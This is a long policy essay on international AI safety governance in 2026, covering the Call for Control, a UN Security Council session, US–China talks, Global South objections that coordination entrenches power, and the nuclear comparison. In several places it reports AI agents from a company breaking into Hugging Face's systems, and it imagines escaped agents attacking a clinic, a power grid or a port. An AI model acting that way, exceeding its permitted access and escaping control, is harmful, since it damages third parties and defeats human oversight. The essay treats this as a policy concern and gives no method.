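The text remained open to other leaders. On 22 September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as 21 countries and the Commission, but this count most likely includes Finland twice. Finland and Norway do not appear to have issued a longer list, so it is unclear whether anyone else had joined by December 2026.

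France has since promoted its own appeal, President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The French group CeSIA objected that the appeal has no means of enforcement. Still, companies that build frontier models have signed it, unlike the Finnish and Norwegian appeal.

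### Could existing law already bind the companies?

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch thinks the leaders misunderstood the problem. According to cash.ch, he believes people are losing control of the companies that make AI rather than of the technology. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, he argues, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He says the EU and the American government could act at once by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable. He expects the irresponsible conduct would soon end if executives faced prison and their companies faced fines in the billions.

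The objection is hardest for von der Leyen to answer because, within Europe, her own Commission can already demand some of what she was asking for. It enforces the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

Computer-crime law is a less certain remedy. It usually requires intent, and nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company was at fault in some other way. A civil claim may be easier, since a victim can argue that the company took too little care. Spielkamp's plan also depends on the US government, whose president has dismissed AI risks as a "hoax", according to The Straits Times.

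Even vigorous enforcement would help some victims much more than others. If an escaped agent deleted a Nairobi clinic's records, the clinic could go to the Kenyan police, but the police would have little power over a company in California. That is a reason to build international reporting and verification as well, but not to delay enforcement in Europe while governments discuss them.

### The Security Council session

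France held the UN Security Council's presidency in September and convened a session on AI on the 23rd. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio and three company heads: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Amodei and Delangue were due to speak remotely, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

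Altman warned that people might lose control of AI's future, or that one person, company or country might use the most powerful models to impose its views on everyone else. He said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei said governments should agree to outlaw AI-assisted work on biological weapons, test models by shared standards, improve verification and set up an international system for reporting serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)).

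Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, saw the greatest danger in unequal access between attackers and defenders, large companies and everyone else, and powerful states and other states. He also defended open-source models as affordable tools for defence, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). The argument suits his company, which hosts such models, but it also matters to hospitals and ministries that cannot pay for closed systems.

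The American and Chinese speakers disagreed about global rules. Michael Kratsios again rejected them, arguing that governments cannot effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand. He wanted each country to build its own expertise and share good practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency responses and international cooperation. Kratsios's objection is reasonable for detailed rules, which can become outdated, but incomplete understanding is also a reason to test models before release.

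The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Pakistan held elected seats on the Council in 2026, so they could take part as members. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to shape. She did not want AI to reproduce the economic imbalances of earlier decades.

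Her prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, gave the General Assembly a concrete reason for this concern the same day. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that she linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt, and backed a capacity-building fund. The country supplies much of the world's cobalt, so it is already part of the AI economy, but mainly as a source of raw materials.

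### Pacing as gatekeeping

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Council that his government took calls to pace frontier AI seriously. He then warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Gatekeeping here means using safety rules, by intent or in effect, to keep others from a technology one already has. As an argument, his warning needs roughly these premises:

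1. Slowing frontier AI requires limits on who may train, buy or release the most capable systems.
2. The few countries and companies now in the lead would design and apply those limits.
3. Their limits would hold back newcomers more than themselves.
4. Developing countries need the technology and are entitled to use it for peaceful purposes.

If all four hold, slowing AI would preserve the leaders' advantage even if they were sincerely worried about safety.

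Pakistan had made a similar argument a year before the September proposals, when its defence minister told the Council that AI must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. At another Council debate, on 24 November 2026, Ambassador Syed Haider Shah said that measures taken in the name of technological security must not block other countries' access to technology and infrastructure, according to the Turkish report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. Pakistan also accepts some limits on AI. News' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reports that Shah wanted people to keep control of decisions on using nuclear weapons.

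The second premise is well supported. The petitioners in the companies appealed to the US government, and the two leading powers have set up talks that no other country can join. At the November debate, Secretary-General António Guterres also said that developing countries had had little influence over the technologies that will shape their economies (Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*).

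The third is weaker because it depends on what a pacing agreement restricts. A cap on the largest training runs would first affect American and Chinese companies, and developers elsewhere could catch up. A ban on selling advanced chips would have the opposite effect. The United States already restricts chip exports for reasons of security and competition, so gatekeeping can happen without a pacing agreement. An agreement would fit Dar's description if it let the leaders continue training while denying chips to everyone else, but it would be difficult to call gatekeeping if it limited the leaders' own training and expired on a published date.

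On the fourth premise, a country can need AI without needing the next frontier model. The World Bank thinks AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly close gaps in power, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates a far more modest gain for sub-Saharan Africa, about 4% of extra output over ten years under the right circumstances. If electricity and training are the main obstacles, slower frontier development would harm these countries less than Dar's warning suggests, provided they could still get today's models and the chips to run them.

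### Disagreement in the General Assembly

Developing countries spoke about AI in the General Assembly the same week, and they disagreed about almost everything except the value of the technology.

Türkiye wanted the most ambitious international rules. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called for a UN convention on AI, and his foreign minister signed the Call for Control. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that a technology affecting every state needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The two demands are compatible, but a convention would not guarantee every state a say in the rules, since a small group of states can draft a treaty and invite the others to join later.

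India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, stressed each nation's right to develop its own models and use them according to its own priorities. Doing so is realistic for India, which has AI companies and a very large market. That right is less useful to Belize, whose prime minister, John Briceño, warned that badly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules from elsewhere. A country of Belize's size will probably always import its models, so it needs influence over the rules other governments make.

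Nigeria objected to putting risk first. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but emphasised health, education and farming. Iluobe and Selvan gave Nigeria's national strategy their top safety grade, so the speech does not prove that the country neglects safety.

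President Javier Milei of Argentina rejected even national rules made in advance. He said government control over innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create. He also promised tax incentives, along with limited liability for companies operating with AI agents. His position is close to that of Donald Trump, who told the Assembly that people were exaggerating AI's dangers, as he said they had done with climate change.

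Milei's policy is almost the opposite of Spielkamp's, and it could affect Argentina's neighbours. If a company moved its AI agents to Argentina to escape liability and one of them hacked a Uruguayan bank, Argentina's deregulation would have harmed another developing country. A forum that gives the Global South more seats will have to settle conflicts between developing countries as well as conflicts between rich and poor ones.

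### The US–China dialogue

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations before Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. The White House announced that they had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

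US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan in more detail in November. Each side would promptly warn the other about serious incidents. They would also exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report. Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng to create the dialogue and said the two sides would advance it in Shenzhen (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

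Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, but his wording varied. In one version, people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, which appears in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, both sides agreed only that a person must be involved before any "major military operation". The second version might not cover a drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control.

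The presidents discussed AI before the end of November, so the promised exchange met its deadline if that discussion counts. But accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention a separate session of the dialogue, and the governments do not appear to have announced one. It is also unclear whether the incident channel is working.

The other 191 UN members are outside the talks, including all 20 states behind the Call. The United States and China have about 22% of the world's population, more than three times the Call's share, but population is a poor measure of influence. Every American and Chinese citizen counts as represented in this comparison, while more than a billion Indians have no representative in the talks.

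### Should the two leading powers handle urgent matters?

The case for leaving urgent matters to the American and Chinese governments is partly that they can act quickly. Most frontier developers are in their countries, so they can order a company to stop an experiment before a larger forum could meet. They also have the most to fear from a misunderstanding. If an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and an immediate call could prevent retaliation. The United States also rejects global rules but is willing to talk to China, so insisting on a universal agreement could result in no agreement at all.

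Above all, an agreement between the two leaders could ease the race that the companies' employees described, because neither would have to fear the other pulling ahead during a slowdown.

But they have not yet agreed to slow anything. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the same rules increased scrutiny of processor exports to several other countries. Those countries can be affected by the rivalry but have no part in the talks about managing it.

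The two governments may also share an interest in staying ahead of everyone else. If they decide which capabilities are too dangerous to spread, they could be protecting the world from a weapon, their own companies from competitors, or both. Outsiders could not easily tell which, because the governments do not have to publish their reasons.

Third countries can also be victims. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in California and entered the computers that run the port of Mombasa, American officials might warn their Chinese counterparts under the arrangement Bessent described, but would have no duty to warn Kenya. Australia, a close American ally with its own safety institute, waited months for OpenAI's email about its hacked website.

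The argument from speed therefore supports a direct line between the United States and China, but not keeping their warnings from other affected governments. Passing on a warning takes minutes and need not reveal how a model works. The Call's signatories have already asked for shared incident reporting, and the two countries could begin it without accepting a new institution or a limit on their companies. Governments expect to negotiate thresholds for future models over months or years, which leaves time to hear from countries that will use the models but never build one.

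## The argument that coordination reproduces existing power

Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping is one version of a broader criticism: that international coordination on AI safety reproduces existing inequalities of power. Different critics stress different parts of this argument. Put together, it has five steps:

1. A few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, laboratories and money, so they convene the forums.
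2. The convenors choose the members and define "safety".
3. The lists of risks then follow what the convenors recognise as dangerous.
4. The remedies protect the convenors' lead.
5. Other governments get seats without the specialists, computers or money to use them, so their presence changes little.

The critics' argument does not depend on bad faith. Suppose a British official sincerely fears AI-assisted weapons. She invites the specialists she knows, they recommend tests their laboratories can run, and she shares the results with governments she trusts. Each choice is reasonable, but people in most countries have no part in any of them. According to Okolo and Raji, this pattern sustains itself because richer countries and companies improve their technology, gain more influence over the rules and use that influence to stay ahead.

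### What "coloniality" adds

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) supplied the historical part of the argument. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at Google's DeepMind, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry.

They use "coloniality" to mean the patterns of power that survive after colonial rule ends. An independent country may still have the courts, official language and export trade that its colonisers set up. In AI governance, they see a centre that sets the norms and a periphery that has to accept them. One of their examples is the Osaka Track, a declaration on data flows from the 2019 G20 summit, which India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign because they felt it did not reflect their priorities.

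The argument from coloniality is that Kenya has fewer AI laboratories than Britain partly because of institutions built under colonial rule, and that the gap will persist unless those institutions change. The argument also concerns knowledge, because the stronger side decides what counts as harm. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, gives the example of South Africa's smart identity card, which reminds some citizens of the register that the apartheid government used to segregate people by race. An engineer who checked only whether the card identified people correctly would miss this association.

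Png also describes a "paradox of participation", in which a forum admits more people while the same people keep control of its agenda, resources and decisions. She does not regard the Global South as passive, and points out that its governments helped shape UN norms during decolonisation. *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (Muldoon and Wu, 2023) extends the idea to labour, arguing that claims about AI's objectivity hide the exploitation of workers around the world.

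Some of the historical evidence is weak. Mohamed and colleagues write that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election before using them in the United States and Britain. The dates fit Nigeria, but Kenya voted nine months after the 2016 American election, in which the company worked for Donald Trump's campaign.

Colonial history is also a poor predictor of who joined the inner group at Bletchley and Seoul, and present wealth is a better one. Singapore and South Korea, both former colonies, belonged to the group, while Thailand, which no European power colonised, signed neither summit's texts. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn against dividing the world into two simple camps. The five steps do not depend on colonial history, since they could all be true of a group of countries that became rich last year.

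### Where the computing power is

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters (large groups of chips that work together) in May 2025. China had 15%, and all other countries, with about 78% of the world's people, shared the remaining tenth. Germany, Japan and France, long leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

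Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. This figure counts chips that Chinese companies own, while the earlier 15% figure counts clusters in China, so the difference between them does not show that China's share fell.

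Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

The gap is expensive to close. Carnegie Endowment researchers expected companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026, including about $670 billion from the largest American technology companies. The global fund that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed would have $3 billion, about 0.3% of that total. The researchers also consider the American lead fragile, because power grids, permits and political opposition are slowing construction while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital. But in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* still placed the United States and China far ahead of everyone else.

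### Do the strongest convene?

The United States has the most computing power but has convened surprisingly few of the international forums on AI safety. It launched the safety institutes' network in San Francisco, but Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted the summits, and the UN, which has no frontier laboratory, opened the Global Dialogue. China's new organisation fits the critics' account better, since China is by far the strongest AI developer in it. Taiwan hardly fits the account at all, because it makes the chips everyone else depends on but is not a UN member and signed none of the summit texts.

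American power may have mattered more for the wording. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration after rejecting the fuller Paris statement, though nobody has shown that it demanded the cuts. A government can influence a text without hosting the meeting if others badly want its signature, so the critics would do better to ask which governments the convenors most need to sign.

### Who chooses the members and defines safety?

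The Bletchley summit supports the critics' argument most clearly. The British government chose frontier AI as the subject, picked the guests and limited the most practical session to its partners. The safety institutes' network also supports their argument, because it seems to have no published rule for joining.

TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* reports the findings of MAP-AI, a project on participation in AI governance. Its organisers concluded that corporate and government interests from the Global North had captured the summits from Bletchley to Paris, and that civil society from the Global South had a largely symbolic role. The claim of capture is harder to accept than the claim about civil society, because India co-chaired the Paris summit and China signed its statement while the United States and Britain refused.

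The UN Dialogue is evidence against the critics' argument, because every member state could attend and the General Assembly chose its topics. The Council of Europe's AI convention is harder to classify. According to Okolo and Raji, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate it, but no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. Exclusion from the negotiations is therefore not the only reason a country might not have signed.

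### Whose dangers reach the list?

Before the summits began, Mohamed and colleagues criticised the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and others drew up in California in 2017, for focusing on a narrow list of risks. They argued that the principles concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of very advanced AI, and did not recognise that people in conflict zones in developing countries face security risks first. Their point about the missing perspective is fair, although the principles also cover privacy and shared prosperity.

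The governments at Bletchley called everyday harms "critically important" but treated frontier risks as more urgent, which partly supports the critics. The evidence from New Delhi is ambiguous. India's priorities shaped the agenda there, as Britain's had at Bletchley, but the resulting text is about access and does not mention risk. Hosts therefore do influence the agenda, but not always in favour of rich countries' fears.

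The two expert reports are weaker evidence for the critics, because their mandates explain the differences between them better than the experts' nationalities do.

### Whose lead do the remedies protect?

Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own risk thresholds and has to consult only its home government, "as appropriate". This leaves control with the companies and governments that already have it, as the critics would expect.

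Export controls on chips protect a lead more directly, but the United States imposed them itself, without agreement at any summit. The World Internet Conference groups export controls with "technological blockades" and argues that they have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may even weaken the countries that use them. It is a Chinese-led body with an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, the controls do not protect the lead very well.

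The US government, which has the largest lead in AI, has also resisted global rules most firmly, and this is the hardest fact for the critics to explain. If safety coordination protected American companies, Washington should want more of it. Critics can answer that a leader also benefits from having no rules. That may be true, but if both rules and their absence confirm the argument, no evidence could count against it. It is fairer to ask whom each measure burdens. A requirement to let outsiders test a model burdens its developer, while a ban on selling chips burdens the buyer.

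### What does a seat change?

Because Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, a joint test included ten new fraud tasks that would probably not exist otherwise. A country's research capacity can also be wasted without membership. India has the researchers but is not a member, so Canada's institute handled the tests in Telugu.

Seats in an international body can also matter when many countries vote together. Most of the 117 governments that approved the UN's scientific panel have no frontier laboratory, but they outvoted the country with the most frontier laboratories. However, they could not have used such a vote to make a company publish its test results.

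Training more specialists will not be enough if they leave. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent moves abroad, attracted by better salaries and equipment. A government can fund a researcher's doctorate, and she can later represent another country at a summit.

### Replies to the critics

The record is mixed on whether small groups act faster, a view Adan attributes to officials in rich countries. Ten members launched the institutes' network six months after the Seoul summit, but the 27 governments that signed the ministers' statement there missed their own target of proposing risk thresholds by the Paris summit. The UN's panel published its brief on loss of control about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

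Adan answers that excluded countries have expertise, some of it from collecting and labelling data, and that governments that feel valued early tend to stay committed. The second point is weaker, because Brazil signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, and Nigeria signed the first three summit texts but not the fourth.

Wiaterek and colleagues argue that catastrophic risks fall on everyone, and perhaps hardest on poor countries. They cite a 2022 ransomware attack that hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and cost about 2.4% of the country's annual output. They also report that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021, but these two figures can't both be right, because $4.12 billion is less than 0.2% of Africa's GDP. The Costa Rican case alone shows how badly an attack can damage a small state.

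Podar and colleagues add that companies may move dangerous practices to places with weak rules, as exporters of toxic waste did in the 1980s before governments adopted the Basel Convention to control the trade.

Critics can accept all this and still ask why the countries at greatest risk have the least say. Png argues that the people who bear a harm should define it. This is persuasive for harms people have already experienced, such as biased credit scores or failed translations, but less so for a severe loss of control over AI, which nobody has experienced. Still, every country has a stake in deciding how much risk of losing control is acceptable.

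Safety work helps people adopt AI. Wiaterek and colleagues use the Kenyan payment service M-PESA as their example. Podar and colleagues credit it with lifting 194,000 households out of poverty, but also note new kinds of fraud and a concentration of power in a few companies. Kenya's central bank let the service start in 2007 and supervised it while it grew, and detailed regulations followed years later, so the history does not show that strict rules have to come first.

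Critics answer that this depends on whose safety the tests cover. A clinic in Kisumu gains little confidence from learning that a model will not help build a weapon if nobody has checked its medical advice in Dholuo, a local language. Wiaterek and colleagues largely agree, since they want safety rules to fit local conditions.

**A government that demands a voice may not speak for its people.** Png raises this problem herself. Kenya's government introduced a national digital identity system, and the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission challenged it in court as a violation of privacy and equality. In January 2020 the High Court stopped the government from collecting DNA and precise location data. A Kenyan diplomat defending the system abroad would have represented the government against some of its own citizens.

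This is a good reason to admit civil society alongside governments, but it doesn't justify leaving decisions to the United States or the European Union, whose leaders Kenyans cannot vote out and whose courts they can rarely use.

Wider membership can weaken a text, but one powerful government's objections can weaken it more than dozens of new members do. Adan accepts that a larger and more varied group can prolong or derail negotiations. The New Delhi declaration appears to show this, since it had the most endorsers and some of the weakest wording, but nothing suggests that Bhutan or the Maldives asked for human rights to be removed. The UN co-chairs avoided the problem by writing a summary that no government had to approve.

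### The nuclear comparison

In September 2026, the leaders behind the Call for Control proposed exploring an institution much like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The nuclear record therefore helps show what countries without the most dangerous technology might get from such a body.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, requires countries that can help them develop it to do so, and obliges all members to pursue disarmament talks in good faith.

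| What the treaty offered | What happened | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer countries with the bomb | Nine states have nuclear weapons | Company thresholds and national chip controls |
| Peaceful technology and help with it | The IAEA gives training, equipment and advice | Voluntary frameworks and training places |
| Talks on disarmament | Stockpiles fell sharply after the Cold War, but all five states still have them | Calls to slow frontier AI, with no agreed limits |

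The top row describes a success. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Countries that gave up the option benefited because most of their neighbours gave it up too.

The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities and helps its members use nuclear technology for cancer treatment, food safety and water management. Members' compulsory dues pay for most of the inspection work, while most of the technical help depends on voluntary contributions. Inspections, which reassure the nuclear powers, therefore have more secure funding than the technical help that developing countries want most.

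The Envoy article by a former IAEA employee describes another weakness. Officials from developing countries held senior posts at the agency, but their countries often had few specialists and little research funding. Access to the most advanced nuclear science still depended on the priorities of a few states. The article is one person's account and gives no figures on the agency's aid, but the problem it describes resembles what Png calls the paradox of participation.

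Many governments think the nuclear powers have not kept their disarmament commitments under the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. In 2008, the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their export rules, allowing it to buy civilian nuclear technology even though it had built weapons outside the 1970 treaty, so India ultimately lost little by staying out. Pakistan also built weapons outside the treaty but got no such exemption, which may partly explain why its diplomats distrust technology controls.

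Technical help can also fail when it ignores local conditions. Wiaterek and colleagues cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced power. They attribute such failures to neglected local risks, though the fall of President Ferdinand Marcos and the Chernobyl disaster, both in 1986, also helped end the project.

AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that make a similar bargain harder. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, but anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. Chips are easier to track, since TSMC makes almost all the leading ones. A hospital can treat cancer with radiation without using weapons-grade material, while the same AI model might advise both a doctor and an attacker. Private companies also own most frontier models, whereas the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty owned their weapons.

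Countries without frontier laboratories also have less to bargain with. In the 1960s Sweden could offer to give up a nuclear bomb it was capable of building, but Zambia has no comparable offer to make because it cannot build a frontier model. It does have copper and customers, and larger groups of countries have data and markets that AI companies want. Countries without frontier laboratories have so far received few firm promises, but they have not signed away any rights either.

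Chesterman argues that major new institutions usually require a crisis, as when the IAEA was created after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. At the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, he found no support for an ambitious AI body and no money to fund one. The break-in at Hugging Face led 20 states to issue an appeal, which is much weaker than a treaty.

### Remedies for unequal participation

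Reserved seats are the easiest remedy. The UN already requires one of the Dialogue's two co-chairs to come from a developing country, and Okolo and Raji want leadership to rotate more widely. They also want forums to measure inclusion and give governments a way to complain. The effect of reserved seats depends on who they are for. The IAEA's board, for example, reserves a group of seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. In AI, a reserved seat would be most valuable where officials and companies discuss risk thresholds, and most countries have no seat in those discussions.

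Funding delegations would help governments and campaigners that have views to contribute but cannot afford to travel. At $5,000 a trip, sending two specialists from each of about 130 developing countries to a meeting would cost $1.3 million. CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for stronger Global South participation in AI governance discussions* reports that an African digital rights group asked in March 2026 for meaningful participation by Global South actors in the UN process. Travel funding would meet part of that request, but it would not prevent visa refusals or cover the work of studying drafts between meetings.

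Okolo and Raji suggest that Global Majority countries create their own funding, including "AI development bonds". But bonds have to be repaid, so they are better suited to funding a data centre with paying customers than a delegation or a safety test.

Shared testing capacity would probably bring the most change for the money. Podar and colleagues ask rich countries to help set up safety institutes in the Global South, beginning with a study of the obstacles, and to coordinate emergency responses. Okolo and Raji propose regional centres in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. Several countries could share specialists and computers there, and a test in Portuguese or Kiswahili would be useful in more than one country. Such centres could also add new harms to the list of risks, because they would collect evidence themselves instead of waiting for others to do it. Their weakness is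 that companies can refuse them access to closed models.

Benefit-sharing, the most ambitious remedy, could mean money, cheap computing time or help in adapting models to local needs. Png warns that patents and licence fees can block such transfers even when a donor is willing. A levy of 0.1% on the world's spending on data centres in 2026 would raise almost $1 billion, roughly the top of the UN advisers' estimate of what serious capacity building costs each year. But most of that money could not be raised without the agreement of the United States, whose government opposes global rules.

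Benefits can also substitute for influence. A health ministry that relies on free computing time from an American or Chinese company may hesitate to publish a bad test result for that company's model. A partial safeguard, based on the IAEA's budget, is to pay for inspections and technical help from the same compulsory dues, so that no donor can cut one and keep the other.
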